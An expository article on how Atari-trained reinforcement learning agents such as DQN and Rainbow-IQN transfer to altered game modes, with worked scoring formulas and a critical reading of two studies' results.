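# Testing Atari-trained agents on altered versions of their games

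## Atari games, their switches, and how a transfer test works

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, takes actions, receives a numerical reward for some of them, and adjusts itself to collect more. Games for the Atari 2600, a home console released in 1977, have been a standard test of such agents since the early 2010s, and agents now outscore people on many of them.

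An agent is usually scored on the same game it trained on, so its score alone doesn't show what it has learned. One way to find out is a transfer test, in which researchers change the game slightly, for instance by speeding up the traffic or hiding the bricks, and have the trained agent play again. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) found that DQN, a well-known agent, mostly scored far below what the same algorithm reached when it trained on the altered game.

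### The emulator and the agent

Most of these experiments run on the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues introduced in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012). ALE is built around Stella, an open-source emulator (a program that imitates the console's hardware on a modern computer). At each step, the agent receives the current screen as a 160-by-210-pixel image and chooses one of 18 joystick actions (nine stick positions, each with or without the button). The emulator then advances the game, and ALE returns the change in score as the reward. An episode runs from a reset to the end of the game.

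The console has only 128 bytes of working memory, which have to hold nearly everything that changes during play, from the position of a paddle to the number of lives left. ALE can pass those bytes to the agent in place of the picture. It can also save a game's state and restore it later.

Most agents repeat each chosen action for four or five frames. They take in the last few frames together because a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving. A common training budget is 200 million frames, or about 38 days of play at normal speed. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) caution in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that in some games an agent can maximise its score by repeating a loop of small rewards while ignoring what a person would take to be the point of the game.

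### How DQN learns

The 2018 experiment used DQN (deep Q-network), an agent introduced in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). A later version learned 49 games with one network design and one set of tuning parameters. It passed 75% of a professional player's level on more than half of them, according to *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015).

DQN is a neural network that takes in four frames and outputs one number per action. Each number, written Q(s, a), estimates how much reward will follow if the agent takes action a in situation s and chooses the best action from then on, with later rewards counting for less. The agent usually takes the action with the highest number, but occasionally picks one at random so that it keeps trying different actions.

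Learning consists of making these estimates agree with one another. After each action the agent has a reward r and a new situation s′, and it can compute an error:

error = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here γ is the discount on later rewards, usually 0.99, and the maximum runs over all actions a′ available in the new situation. Suppose that in Breakout, a game of knocking bricks out of a wall with a ball, the network estimates the value of moving left as 2.0. The ball then breaks a brick, for a reward of 1, and the best action in the next situation has an estimated value of 2.5. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 2.5, or about 3.5. The estimate was about 1.5 too low, so training adjusts the network's weights slightly to raise it.

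Two techniques keep this training stable. The agent stores its last million or so steps and trains on random samples of them, because consecutive frames are too alike to learn from in order. A second copy of the network, updated less often, supplies the target values so that they don't shift with every correction. DQN also clips every reward to −1, 0 or 1, so the same settings work for games with very different scales of points.

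This procedure only requires the network to produce values that fit the situations met in training, not to learn the rules of the game. Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering*, point out that each value sums over everything that happens afterwards, so changing the rules in one part of a game can alter the correct values throughout it. There is no formal guarantee about the network's output for screens that never came up in training. Some of what it has learned may still carry over, but how much has to be determined by experiment.

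Four other agents recur in this literature:

- Rainbow-IQN is a descendant of DQN that adds several later improvements and estimates the whole spread of possible future rewards instead of only the average.
- PPO learns probabilities for the actions directly and limits how far each update can move them.
- A3C runs many copies of the agent in parallel, all of them updating one shared network.
- IMPALA also collects play from many copies, but sends it to a central learner that corrects for the copies being slightly out of date.

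### Sticky actions

The original games have almost no randomness. The same actions from the same start lead to the same outcome, so an agent can score well by memorising a sequence of button presses and ignoring the screen. Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with a deliberately simple algorithm called the Brute, which searches for good sequences and replays the best one it has found. After 50 million frames, it averaged 1,432 points in Space Invaders, compared with 673 for DQN.

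Under their remedy, sticky actions, the emulator has a 25% chance at each frame of repeating the previous action instead of taking the agent's new one. When they trained both algorithms again under this rule, the Brute's score fell to 148 points, while DQN's stayed where it was, at 687. So DQN had not learned a fixed list of moves in Space Invaders.

Sticky actions affect only the agent's timing. They leave the game's rules and appearance unchanged, so an agent that copes with them may still fail when the game is altered to shift a paddle or change a car's speed. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environments*, the current ALE documentation, the recommended version of each game uses sticky actions with a 25% probability, while an older version that remains popular does not use them. Because the setting differs between studies and can lower scores, comparisons between papers have to account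 for it.

### What the switches did

Early Atari cartridges were too small for menus, so players changed the settings with switches on the console. According to the hobbyist blog Nerdly Pleasures (2015), every switch except the power switch fed one bit to the running program, which the game's programmers could use however they liked. By convention, the select switch stepped through different versions of the game. The two difficulty switches were meant as handicaps, one for each player, and Atari's service manual for the console describes the same two choices.

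For years ALE offered only the default game, the version the cartridge starts in. Version 0.6, released in 2017 alongside work by Machado and colleagues (journal version 2018), added control over both settings. Bellemare wrote in *Introducing the ALE 0.6* that until then "our AI agents have all been playing the easiest levels".

Researchers write a combination of settings as, for example, m1d0, for mode 1 and difficulty 0. The mode numbers follow the cartridge's internal codes and can skip values. Breakout's twelve modes are numbered 0, 4, 8 and so on up to 44, so mode 12 is the fourth. Of the 60 games that Machado and colleagues list, 48 have more than one combination. Those 48 games have 414 combinations in total, a count that Farebrother and colleagues and others quote. It includes each game's default, so there are 366 altered versions, or variants. The number of combinations per game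 varies widely. Asteroids has 66 and Space Invaders has 32, while twelve games, including Montezuma's Revenge, have only the default.

Some changes are slight. In Freeway, where the player steers a chicken across a busy road, the difficulty switch sets whether a collision knocks the chicken back one lane or all the way to the start. In Space Invaders, the switch widens the player's cannon, making the cannon easier to hit. Other changes alter what the player has to do. For example, half of the Space Invaders modes make the invaders invisible.

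### Three ways to alter a game

The first way to alter a game is to use its switches. A big advantage is that game makers designed the variants they select decades ago to entertain people, so none can have been made to trip up a particular agent. The hardware also left little room for variants to differ from the default game. But one setting often changes several things together. Mode 1 of Freeway adds buses, puts more vehicles in some lanes and speeds up all the traffic, so if an agent fails there, the score alone does not show which change caused the failure.

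Memory edits are more selective. A running game keeps the positions of its objects in those 128 bytes, so a researcher who knows which byte holds a position can overwrite it while the game runs. For example, writing the same value into the byte for the opponent's height in Pong after every frame would hold that paddle still. This comes close to an intervention, a deliberate change to one part of the game with everything else held fixed. However, memory edits can't change the game's rules, which are in the cartridge's program code. Here too, the researcher chooses the change.

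The third way is to rewrite the game as a new program that looks and plays like the original but lets the experimenter change any rule. Each game takes a good deal of work, and the copy may differ from the original in ways that matter to an agent trained on one and tested on the other. Farebrother and colleagues compared their approach with an earlier project that made a single game, Amidar, adjustable. They preferred the console's own modes, which they considered more comprehensive and freer of the experimenter's bias. Their preference seems right for a broad survey of how well agents transfer, but less persuasive for finding out which feature of a game an agent relies on, because the original designers had no reason to vary one feature at a time.

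### Running the test and scoring it

In a zero-shot test, the researcher trains an agent on the default game, stops its learning, and runs it on the variant. Farebrother and colleagues, for instance, trained for 50 million frames and then averaged the score over 100 episodes of the variant. In fine-tuning, the agent continues training on the variant, starting from the weights it learned on the default game. Rusu and colleagues fine-tuned for 10 million steps, a twentieth of what they gave agents that learned a variant from scratch. They also trained new networks on the variant for the same 10 million steps. Without that control, a good result after fine-tuning might only mean that the variant is quick to learn.

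A raw score on a variant means little by itself, because the variant may be harder or may award points differently. Researchers therefore turn it into a ratio, and two ratios are common. The first divides by a from-scratch baseline, the score of the same algorithm trained only on the variant:

share of baseline = score on the variant / from-scratch baseline

This measure compares what the agent can already do when it first plays the variant with what the same algorithm could have learned by training on it. The baseline accounts for the variant's difficulty but requires training a new agent for every variant. Rusu and colleagues stress that their baseline agents were generally not near-optimal, so an agent can score above 100% of the baseline, as the agent trained on the default game did in some Breakout variants.

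The second ratio, the retained score, compares the agent with itself. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

retained score = (r_var − r_min) / (r_org − r_min)

where r_var is the agent's score on the variant, r_org its score on the original game and r_min a floor. This answers a different question, namely how much of its performance the agent loses when the game changes. It needs no further training, but it cannot tell a failure to transfer from a variant that is simply harder for everyone.

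An agent might score 1,000 on the default game and 300 on the variant, where a newly trained agent reaches 400. With a floor of zero, the first agent reaches 75% of the baseline (300/400) but has a retained score of only 30% (300/1,000). The same result can therefore look like a success or a large drop in performance, depending on the formula.

The floor also needs to be chosen carefully. Derstroff and colleagues use the lowest possible score, while other researchers use the score of random play. The two are close in many games but far apart in Boxing, where the lowest possible score is −100 and Bellemare and colleagues measured random play at −1. An agent that scores 80 on the default game and −1 on a variant has dropped to the level of random play. Its retained score is 0% if the floor is random play, but 55% if the floor is the lowest possible score.

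Two further measures serve to compare results across games. The human-normalised score places an agent on a scale between random play and a person:

human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

A value of 1, or 100%, means human level, but that level depends heavily on who played. Kumaran and Hassabis used a professional games tester. The 2012 ALE paper used a beginner, who scored 156 points in Seaquest, slightly fewer than the 160 a program scored by holding down a single action for the whole game.

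The interquartile mean then combines many such scores into one. It drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest, so one enormous score cannot distort the result. If eight games give 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2 and 40, the ordinary mean is about 5.5 and the interquartile mean is 0.7. The interquartile mean would still be 0.7 if the agent had scored zero on the first game, because the lowest scores are dropped too.

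## DQN on variants of Freeway, Hero, Breakout and Space Invaders

Farebrother and colleagues used 13 versions of four games, consisting of each game's default and nine variants. They ran the zero-shot test described earlier with five separately trained agents per game, and the scores below are averages over the five. These agents and the from-scratch baseline agents each trained for 50 million frames. The experiment followed the rules Machado and colleagues had proposed, with sticky actions and all 18 joystick actions available in every game.

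### What the variants change

In Freeway, the player scores a point each time the chicken reaches the far side of the road. The variant m1d0 has the heavier, faster traffic described earlier, and m1d1 adds the harsher collision penalty. m4d0 has the same amount of traffic as the default game, but the vehicles change speed at random. According to Activision's *Freeway manual*, they do so "without regard to lane", so knowing a lane's usual speed no longer helps much.

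In Hero, the player travels through a mine to rescue a trapped miner, and variants m1d0 and m2d0 start at later, harder levels. In Breakout m12d0, the wall of bricks is invisible except for a brief flash when the ball hits a brick. In Space Invaders m1d0, the shields that protect the player's cannon move from side to side. Variant m1d1 also widens the cannon, and m9d0 combines moving shields with invisible invaders.

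A sensible way of playing default Space Invaders should still work when the shields move. Failure in the later levels of Hero is less surprising, because they can contain rooms and obstacles that an agent never reached in training.

### Scores without further training

Three of the results show how widely the outcome varied:

| Variant | Trained on the default game | From-scratch baseline | Share of baseline |
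|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway m4d0 | 15.8 | 29.9 | 53% |
| Freeway m1d0 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 4% |
| Space Invaders m1d0 | 258.9 | 753.6 | 34% |

Machado and colleagues' DQN scores on the default games help show whether a variant is simply harder, because they come from the same algorithm and number of frames. Their agents averaged 31.7 in Freeway and 686.6 in Space Invaders. Agents trained from scratch do almost as well on Freeway m4d0 and slightly better on Space Invaders m1d0, so neither variant is much harder for DQN to learn. Agents trained on the default games score only 15.8 and 258.9 on these variants. That drop must come from what they learned on the default game, and I would give these two rows more weight than any others in the experiment.

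Agents trained from scratch on Freeway m1d0 averaged only 4.8, less than a sixth of the default-game score, so DQN largely failed to learn this variant even when it trained on nothing else.

### Comparison with a constant action

An agent can score some points in these games without looking at the screen. Farebrother and colleagues list a "best action" score for each variant but do not define it. It probably follows the single-action baseline in the original ALE paper, where Bellemare and colleagues reported the score of the best action. On default Freeway, that baseline earned 21.0 points, presumably by always pushing up, while random play earned none. On default Space Invaders, it earned 245.0, against 156.1 for random play.

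If "best action" means the same thing here, it makes a natural floor for the share of baseline:

adjusted share = (score on the variant − best action) / (from-scratch baseline − best action)

In Space Invaders m1d0, the best constant action earns roughly 190 points. The transferred agent scores 258.9, or 34% of the baseline's 753.6. Subtracting the constant-action score from both leaves about 69 and 564, which lowers the share to 12%. Repeating a single action would therefore earn most of the transferred agent's points.

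In Freeway m1d0, repeating the best single action scores 5.0, while the trained agent scores 0.2, so the agent would have done better by ignoring the traffic. Perhaps it had learned when to wait and when to step back in the default traffic, and those habits kept it from crossing once the traffic changed.

The formula doesn't work here because the from-scratch baseline of 4.8 is also below 5.0. Both differences are therefore negative, and dividing −4.8 by −0.2 gives a meaningless 2,400%. The 4% in the table is hardly more informative, since it compares the agent with a baseline that had not learned to play either. Freeway m1d0 shows that training on the default game can leave an agent worse off than a trivial strategy, but not how much transferable skill the agent lacked.

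### The Freeway curve

To find out when the Freeway agent began to do worse on the variants, Farebrother and colleagues saved copies of it at regular points during its training on the default game and ran each copy on the variants. The scores on the variants first rose and then fell as training went on.

They interpret this as overfitting. In ordinary machine learning, a model overfits when it keeps improving on its training examples while getting worse on new ones, usually because it has begun to fit details peculiar to the training set. The Freeway curve has the same shape, with the default game as the training set and the variants as the new examples. The analogy isn't exact, because the agent has no fixed set of examples to memorise. It can generate unlimited new play, but all of it comes from one version of the game, so the paper's word "overspecializes" fits better.

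In default Freeway, Machado and colleagues recorded average DQN scores of 13.8 after 10 million frames, 31.7 after 50 million and 33.0 after 200 million. These scores show no sign of the collapse that DQN sometimes suffers late in training. The decline on the variants therefore needs an explanation other than the agents becoming worse at Freeway in general, and specialisation is a good candidate.

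The constant-action scores suggest a possible explanation. Always going up earns about 21 points in the default game, and going up is useful in every variant. To score more than 30, the agent has to dodge vehicles, which it can do by exploiting the particular speeds and spacing of the default traffic. An agent could therefore first learn something general and later add skills that work only in the default game. This is a conjecture, since the curve shows scores and not what the chicken did, but watching the agents at the peak and at the end of training would do much to settle it.

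Stopping early is difficult because the score on the default game is still rising, so it gives no sign of when to stop. A researcher who picks the best copy by trying it on the variant has used the variant to choose the agent, so the result is no longer a clean zero-shot test.

### Adding dropout and L2 regularisation

Regularisation methods discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely. They were standard in image recognition by 2018 but uncommon in deep reinforcement learning. Farebrother and colleagues added two well-known ones to DQN.

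L2 regularisation adds a penalty for large weights to DQN's usual squared error, so that training minimises

loss = error² + λ · (sum of all squared weights)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each update now also pulls every weight a little towards zero. A weight stays large only if it keeps reducing the error by enough to make up for the penalty, so connections that help in just a few situations tend to fade. If λ is too small the penalty changes nothing, and if it is too large the network cannot learn the default game either.

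Dropout acts on the network's units instead of its weights. On each training pass, it switches off each unit in the chosen layers with a fixed probability, so the set of inactive units varies randomly between passes. Suppose one unit responds to a truck at a particular spot in a particular lane. If the network relied on that unit alone to decide when to cross, its estimates would be wrong whenever the unit was off. Training therefore favours estimates that draw on many units. During testing, all the units are on.

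Both methods penalize reliance on narrow or fragile features, in the hope that the features that remain are more general. Neither identifies which features of the game will stay the same in a variant.

Regularisation had a mixed effect on zero-shot scores. In Freeway, the average rose from 0.2 to 5.8 on m1d0 and reached 4.4 on m1d1. In Breakout, the regularised agent did worse than the unregularised one on the hidden-wall variant.

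Regularisation raised the agent's score on Freeway m1d0 29-fold, putting it above the from-scratch baseline of 4.8. But the best constant actions score 5.0 and 4.2 on the same two variants, only 0.8 and 0.2 points below the regularised agents. Regularisation did improve the agent by removing whatever was stopping the chicken from crossing, but an agent that had only learned to keep going up would score nearly the same. The scores are therefore weak evidence that the agent had learned to handle traffic in a more general way.

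### Fine-tuning the whole network

A network can have useful knowledge and still choose bad actions in a changed game. For example, its early layers may detect vehicles well while its final layer assigns them the wrong values. Fine-tuning can reveal such knowledge, because an agent that already has it should need less new training.

Farebrother and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of agents trained with and without regularisation, and compared both groups with agents trained from scratch. They found that regularised training gave the better starting point, and concluded that reusing its features considerably improves DQN's sample efficiency, so that it needs less play to reach a given score. The evidence for regularisation is stronger here than in the zero-shot test, where it helped in some games and hurt in another.

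The strength of the sample efficiency claim depends on which frames are counted. An agent that trains for 50 million frames on the default game and then 50 million on the variant has used 100 million in total. If the default-game agent already exists, only the frames on the variant are new, and the fair comparison is with 50 million frames of training from scratch. If that agent has to be trained for the purpose, the comparison should be with 100 million.

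Variants of the same game can share one agent trained on the default version. Training four default agents and fine-tuning them on nine variants takes 650 million frames, at 50 million per training or fine-tuning run. Training nine agents from scratch takes 450 million frames at 50 million each, or 900 million at 100 million each. So fine-tuning saves frames only if it performs as well as training from scratch for 100 million frames.

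In Hero, the regularised, fine-tuned agents averaged 4,104.6 on m1d0, below the 5,026.8 averaged by agents trained from scratch for 100 million frames. This does not prove that training from scratch is better, because DQN's results in Hero vary widely between runs. On the default game, Machado and colleagues' five runs had a standard deviation of about 3,700 points after 50 million frames, so a difference of about 900 between two five-run averages is not decisive. But the result does not support the claim that fine-tuning saves training, at least when the frames spent on the default game are counted.

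Hero m2d0 is also evidence against the claim. The fine-tuned agents averaged only 211.0 points there, again less than agents trained from scratch. Bellemare and colleagues measured 712 points for random play on the default game. The two figures are not directly comparable because the variant starts at a harder level, but 211 points is very little in a game where DQN can score more than 10,000. What the network had learned about the early levels was of little use in the later ones.

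A baseline trained from scratch for longer is not always harder to beat. In the benchmark by Machado and colleagues, DQN's average score on default Breakout fell from 75.1 after 50 million frames to 57.9 after 100 million and 35.1 after 200 million. If the same happens on the variant, an agent could beat the 100-million-frame baseline partly because that baseline got worse with further training. Reporting the baseline at both training lengths, as the 2018 experiment does, shows whether this happened.

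### Fine-tuning only the early layers

DQN's network has three convolutional layers that detect visual patterns, a fully connected layer that combines them, and an output layer that assigns a value to each action. One might expect the first layers to transfer best, because a car looks much the same in every version of Freeway, whereas the value of stepping in front of it depends on the traffic.

To test this idea, Farebrother and colleagues kept only the early layers of the trained network, gave the later ones new random weights, and trained the result on the variant. They report that fine-tuning the whole network was "consistently better". The later layers' old weights therefore seem to be a better starting point than random ones, even if they are wrong for the new game.

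Hero m2d0 is an exception, since keeping only the three convolutional layers led to an average score of 455.2, more than twice the 211.0 for the whole network. One would expect this if the values learned on the early levels were misleading on the later ones. However, both scores are so low that neither agent can have got far, so I would not conclude much from the difference.

### Visual knowledge or a habit of going up

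Farebrother and colleagues suggest that the gain in Freeway comes from a bias toward moving up, which would involve hardly any visual knowledge.

Such a bias matters because a new DQN agent begins by choosing actions at random and can't learn which ones are good until it receives a reward. In Freeway, the only reward comes from reaching the far side of the road, which a chicken moving at random almost never does. Early learning is therefore slow and uneven even on the default game, where the five DQN runs of Machado and colleagues averaged 13.8 points after 10 million frames, with a standard deviation of 8.1. Heavier traffic makes successful random crossings even rarer, which would explain why agents trained from scratch on m1d0 scored less on average than an agent that always takes the same action.

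An agent that starts with a tendency to go up avoids this problem. It collects points from its first episodes and can spend the rest of training learning to avoid the vehicles. Fine-tuning would then help a great deal even if the network had kept nothing else from the default game. A simple control could separate the two explanations by temporarily biasing an untrained agent towards the "up" action and measuring how much of the advantage of fine-tuning remains. The explanation is weaker for Space Invaders, where even random play scores and a new agent therefore receives rewards from the beginning.

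Farebrother and colleagues also tried meta-learning, which trains a network across many tasks so that it adapts quickly to a new one, but their attempts failed. The switches may offer too little variety, since Breakout has 24 combinations and Hero only five, and DQN needs tens of millions of frames for each additional task. Later researchers kept to ordinary fine-tuning. Some applied it to the newer agent Rainbow-IQN on many more variants, and *Investigating Multi-task Pretraining and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* applied it to IMPALA agents that had first trained on several variants of the same game.

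## All 72 variants of Space Invaders, Breakout and Freeway

The DQN experiment used nine variants from four games, so its results may have depended on which ones the researchers picked. Rusu and colleagues instead tested Rainbow-IQN on every version of Space Invaders, Breakout and Freeway that the console's switches can select, 72 in all including the three default games.

The games' designers built these versions by combining a few changes in every possible way. Each change therefore appears both alone and with others, so a researcher can estimate its effect by itself and test whether that effect depends on the other changes.

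### How the versions are built

| Game | What varies | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | Wide cannon, moving shields, zigzagging bombs, fast bombs, invisible invaders (each on or off) | 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 |
| Breakout | Paddle width (2), rules (3), extras (4) | 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 |
| Freeway | Collision penalty (2), traffic density (4), constant or random speeds (2) | 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 |

In Space Invaders, the mode number is the sum of the values of its changes. Moving shields add 1, zigzagging bombs 2, fast bombs 4 and invisible invaders 8, so mode 13 (8 + 4 + 1) has every change except zigzagging bombs.

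Breakout's regular rules give the player two walls to clear. Timed Breakout has a single wall, which the player must clear as fast as possible, and in Breakthru the ball goes straight through the bricks instead of bouncing off them. Each set of rules also has versions in which the player can steer the ball in flight, can catch it and release it at a lower speed, or must play against an invisible wall. The difficulty switch makes the paddle a quarter narrower.

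### Training and selecting the agents

Rusu and colleagues trained specialist agents from scratch on every version for 200 million steps as a baseline. They also used the specialists for the default games as transfer agents, first without further training and then with 10 million steps of fine-tuning on each variant.

The results of such training depend heavily on settings like the learning rate, and a setting that works for one variant may fail on another. The researchers therefore searched a grid of settings separately for each variant, running every combination with two random seeds. The grid had 32 combinations for specialists (64 runs per variant) and 18 for fine-tuning (36 runs per variant). They reported the average of the best three runs.

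Rusu and colleagues acknowledge that two seeds are few and that this selection risks "maximisation bias", because the best of many noisy runs partly reflects luck. They chose each specialist by its score on the variant itself, but chose the agents in the zero-shot test by their scores on the default game. The bias therefore inflates the specialists' scores on the variants more than the zero-shot scores, so the zero-shot shares of the baseline are probably a little too low.

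### Scores without further training

The default-trained agents transferred best in Breakout, where their median score across the variants was 58% of the specialists'. The median was 9% in Space Invaders and 3% in Freeway. Rusu and colleagues call the amount of transfer surprising, which fits Breakout better than the other two games. In Space Invaders, the default-trained agent beat the default game's constant-action score of 245 on only six of the 31 variants.

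Results varied widely within each game. In Freeway, the agent's score did not drop when the collision penalty became harsher (m0d1), but on the variant with slightly denser traffic (m1d0), the agent scored 0.4, compared with 25.8 for the specialist.

Two other results are especially informative because the variant is hardly harder to learn than the default game:

- **Breakout with an invisible wall (m12d0):** The specialist scored 247, close to the 265 that its counterpart reached on the default game. The default-trained agent scored 22. An agent can keep the ball in play without seeing the bricks, since the ball and paddle remain visible.
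- **Space Invaders with a wide cannon (m0d1):** The specialist scored 1,939, compared with 2,168 on the default game. The default-trained agent scored 106, which is less than random play earns on the default game.

In the second case, the switch changes both how the cannon looks and how easily bombs hit it. The network may fail to recognise the wider shape, or it may recognise it and dodge by too small a margin. The scores are consistent with both explanations. A rebuilt game could separate them by widening the picture of the cannon while leaving the area that bombs can hit unchanged.

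### Analysis of variance, with an invented example

To find out which changes mattered, Rusu and colleagues used analysis of variance, a statistical method that compares the differences between groups with the scatter inside them. Suppose, as an invented example, that a game has one switch that speeds up the ball and another that dims the screen. A researcher tests three agents on each of the four versions and gets these average scores:

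| Invented scores | Normal ball | Fast ball |
|---|---|---|
| **Bright screen** | 100 | 95 |
| **Dim screen** | 90 | 30 |

The fast ball alone lowers the agent's score from 100 to 95, and the dim screen alone lowers it to 90. If the two effects added up, an agent facing both would score 85. It scores 30, and the 55-point difference is the interaction between the two changes.

Two changes that are nearly harmless alone can hurt an agent when combined, if it has only enough slack to absorb one of them. For example, an agent may react quickly enough to return a fast ball it sees at once or a normal ball it sees late, but not a fast ball it sees late.

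The method expresses such an effect as a ratio, F. Suppose that in each group one agent scores 5 points below the group's average, one scores the average and one scores 5 points above it. The variance inside each group is then 25. The variance due to the interaction is 3 × 55² / 4, or about 2,269, where 3 is the number of agents per group and 4 is the number of groups. F is 2,269 / 25, or about 91. If there were no real interaction, F would usually be close to 1.

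F measures how large an effect is relative to the scatter between runs, so a high F doesn't necessarily mean a large effect. Keeping only the best three runs reduces that scatter, which inflates F. The ranking of the factors within a game is more trustworthy than the exact F values.

### Which changes mattered

The researchers ran the analysis twice, on the specialists' scores and on the zero-shot scores of the default-trained agents:

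| Factor | F, learning from scratch | F, zero-shot transfer |
|---|---|---|
| **Space Invaders** | | |
| Wide cannon | 116 | 319 |
| Fast bombs | 314 | 251 |
| Invisible invaders | 1,001 | 208 |
| Moving shields | 126 | 117 |
| Zigzagging bombs | 12 | 6.5 (not significant) |
| **Breakout** | | |
| Rules | 1,369 | 477 |
| Narrow paddle | 56 | 182 |
| Extras | 180 | 178 |
| **Freeway** | | |
| Traffic density | 454 | 1,524 |
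| Random speeds | 91 | 212 |
| Harsher collision penalty | 1.4 (not significant) | 16 |

Different features evidently make a variant hard to learn and hard to transfer to. In Space Invaders, invisible invaders had by far the clearest effect on the specialists, while the wide cannon had the clearest effect on agents transferred from the default game. A specialist can adapt to a wider cannon over 200 million training steps, but it can't compensate as easily for information missing from the screen.

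The Breakout result needs more caution because the analysis used raw scores, and the three sets of rules award points differently. The default-trained agent scored 317 in plain Breakthru, compared with 265 on the version it was trained on. A ball that passes through bricks collects points quickly, so part of the large F for "rules" probably reflects the scoring rather than the agent's ability to adapt.

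### What happens when changes combine

Interactions between changes were statistically significant in all three games, for both learning and transfer. Freeway comes closest to the invented example, with two changes that interact almost as cleanly. The harsher collision penalty made no difference in default traffic, where the agent scored 33.1 with or without it. When vehicles changed speed at random, the agent scored 18.3 with the mild penalty and 13.2 with the harsh one. The agent is hardly ever hit in default traffic, so the penalty matters only once another change causes collisions.

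The full transfer matrix lists these same Freeway scores under the agent trained with the harsher penalty. One of the two tables is probably mislabelled, but the example works with either agent.

In Breakout, one change can reduce the effect of another. Hiding the wall cut the default-trained agent's score by 92% under the regular rules, but by only 38% in Breakthru, where the ball doesn't bounce off the bricks. This difference makes sense if the agent uses the bricks to anticipate where the ball will bounce.

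Rusu and colleagues conclude that agents do badly on variants with several changes because the changes interact strongly, and not only because of their separate effects. The Space Invaders scores don't support this well. Four of the five changes each lowered the default-trained agent's score by at least 80% on their own, so a second change could not lower it much further. Moving shields lowered the score by 1,740 points and zigzagging bombs by 924. Together that is more than the 2,168 points the agent scored without changes, yet it still scored 413 with both. For all ten possible pairs, adding the separate losses predicts a negative score, and the agent does better than that. The analysis counts every such case as an interaction, but the result may only reflect that scores cannot fall below zero.

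This floor also explains why zigzagging bombs appear not to matter for transfer. Alone, they reduced the agent's score by 43%. In the other 15 comparisons, where at least one other change had already lowered the score, adding the zigzag raised it by about 12 points on average. Pooling all 16 comparisons obscures the one in which the agent still had a high score to lose. Analyzing percentage losses would suit these data better than analyzing points.

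### Timed Breakout and the limits of the baseline

In four of the eight Timed Breakout variants, agents trained on the default game beat the specialists:

| Timed Breakout variant | Specialist, 200 million steps | Trained on the default game | New agent, 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (m16d0) | 71.9 | 116.9 | 82.4 |
| Steerable ball (m20d0) | 55.5 | 106.8 | 71.0 |
| Plain, narrow paddle (m16d1) | 55.5 | 62.9 | 76.0 |
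| Steerable ball, narrow paddle (m20d1) | 51.4 | 63.4 | 69.6 |

These results confirm that a specialist's score is not an upper bound. The last column shows this even more clearly than the transfer scores do, because new agents with a twentieth of the training also beat the specialists in all four of these variants and in one other. Evidently the specialists had got stuck or become worse, or the search had missed the settings they needed.

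When the researchers "fine-tuned" the default Space Invaders agent on the same game for 10 million more steps, its score rose from 2,168 to 33,090. A specialist can therefore score far below what is achievable, so a share of the baseline above 100% may reflect a weak specialist more than good transfer.

Rusu and colleagues found the low specialist scores in Timed Breakout surprising because the ball and paddle behave exactly as in regular Breakout. The only on-screen difference they describe is that the timed version shows the elapsed seconds in place of the score. This difference may matter more than it seems, since after 10 million steps, a new agent scored 6.7 in regular Breakout and 82.4 in the timed version.

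One possible explanation is that the agents were rewarded for seconds on the timer instead of points for bricks. ALE calculates the reward from the score in the console's memory, and a game that displays a timer in place of the score might well store the timer in the same bytes. Points depend on a brick's colour, according to the Farama Foundation's *Breakout* page, and a full wall is worth 432 (six rows of 18 bricks, with two rows each at 1, 4 and 7 points). A fine-tuned agent averaged 434 on a timed variant that has only one wall, which also supports this explanation.

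This is a conjecture, but logging the rewards during a single episode would settle it. If it is right, a high score in Timed Breakout means the agent kept the game going for a long time, which is nearly the opposite of the player's goal, so the four cases of superior transfer would not show better play.

### Fine-tuning against both controls

The next table compares fine-tuning with the zero-shot scores and with new agents trained for the same 10 million steps. It gives median shares of the specialists' scores over all variants except the default games:

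| Game | No further training | New agent, 10 million steps | Fine-tuned, 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 9% | 16% | 64% |
| Breakout | 58% | 38% | 100% |
| Freeway | 3% | 27% | 57% |

The fine-tuned agents beat both controls in 65 of the 69 variants. This is much stronger evidence than the 2018 results for reusing a trained network. An agent that scores near zero in the zero-shot test can still have useful knowledge. On Freeway m1d0, fine-tuning raised the default-trained agent's score from 0.4 to 23.6, while a new agent reached 5.9 with the same amount of practice.

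Three of the four exceptions are Timed Breakout variants, where the scores are hard to interpret. The fourth is Freeway m2d1, which combines heavy traffic with the harsher penalty. The default-trained agent never crossed the road in this variant and still scored zero after fine-tuning, while the specialist reached 27.3. The agent could not correct its behavior because it never received a reward, so starting from a bad policy can be worse than starting from a random one.

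Starting from one default-trained agent greatly reduces total training when there are many variants. For Space Invaders, training for 200 million steps on the default game and then 10 million on each of the 31 variants takes 510 million steps, compared with 6.2 billion for training a specialist on every variant. Neither figure includes the search over settings. In the median case, the agents that start from the default-trained one perform about a third worse than the specialists.

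The fine-tuned agents still did poorly in regular Breakout with invisible walls. They reached only 28% of the specialist's score with the normal paddle and 25% with the narrow one, the lowest shares in that game.

### Starting from a different variant

In all the results so far, agents started with the default game, as a human player would. Rusu and colleagues also ran each specialist on every other version of its game without further training. They arranged the scores in a transfer matrix, a grid with a column for each version an agent trained on and a row for each version it played.

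The default game was often not the best starting point, especially for variants with several changes. On m15d1, the Space Invaders variant with all five changes, the default-trained agent scored 15, while an agent trained on m13d1, which lacks only the zigzagging bombs, scored 257.

Transfer also worked better in one direction than the other. An agent trained with moving shields scored 1,227 on the default game, 57% of the specialist's score, while the default-trained agent reached 26% of the specialist's score with moving shields. For fast bombs, the corresponding figures were 59% and 15%. A likely reason for the shield result is that fixed shields let an agent learn tactics tied to particular places on the screen, which fail when the shields move. Tactics learned with moving shields have to work wherever the shields are, including their default positions.

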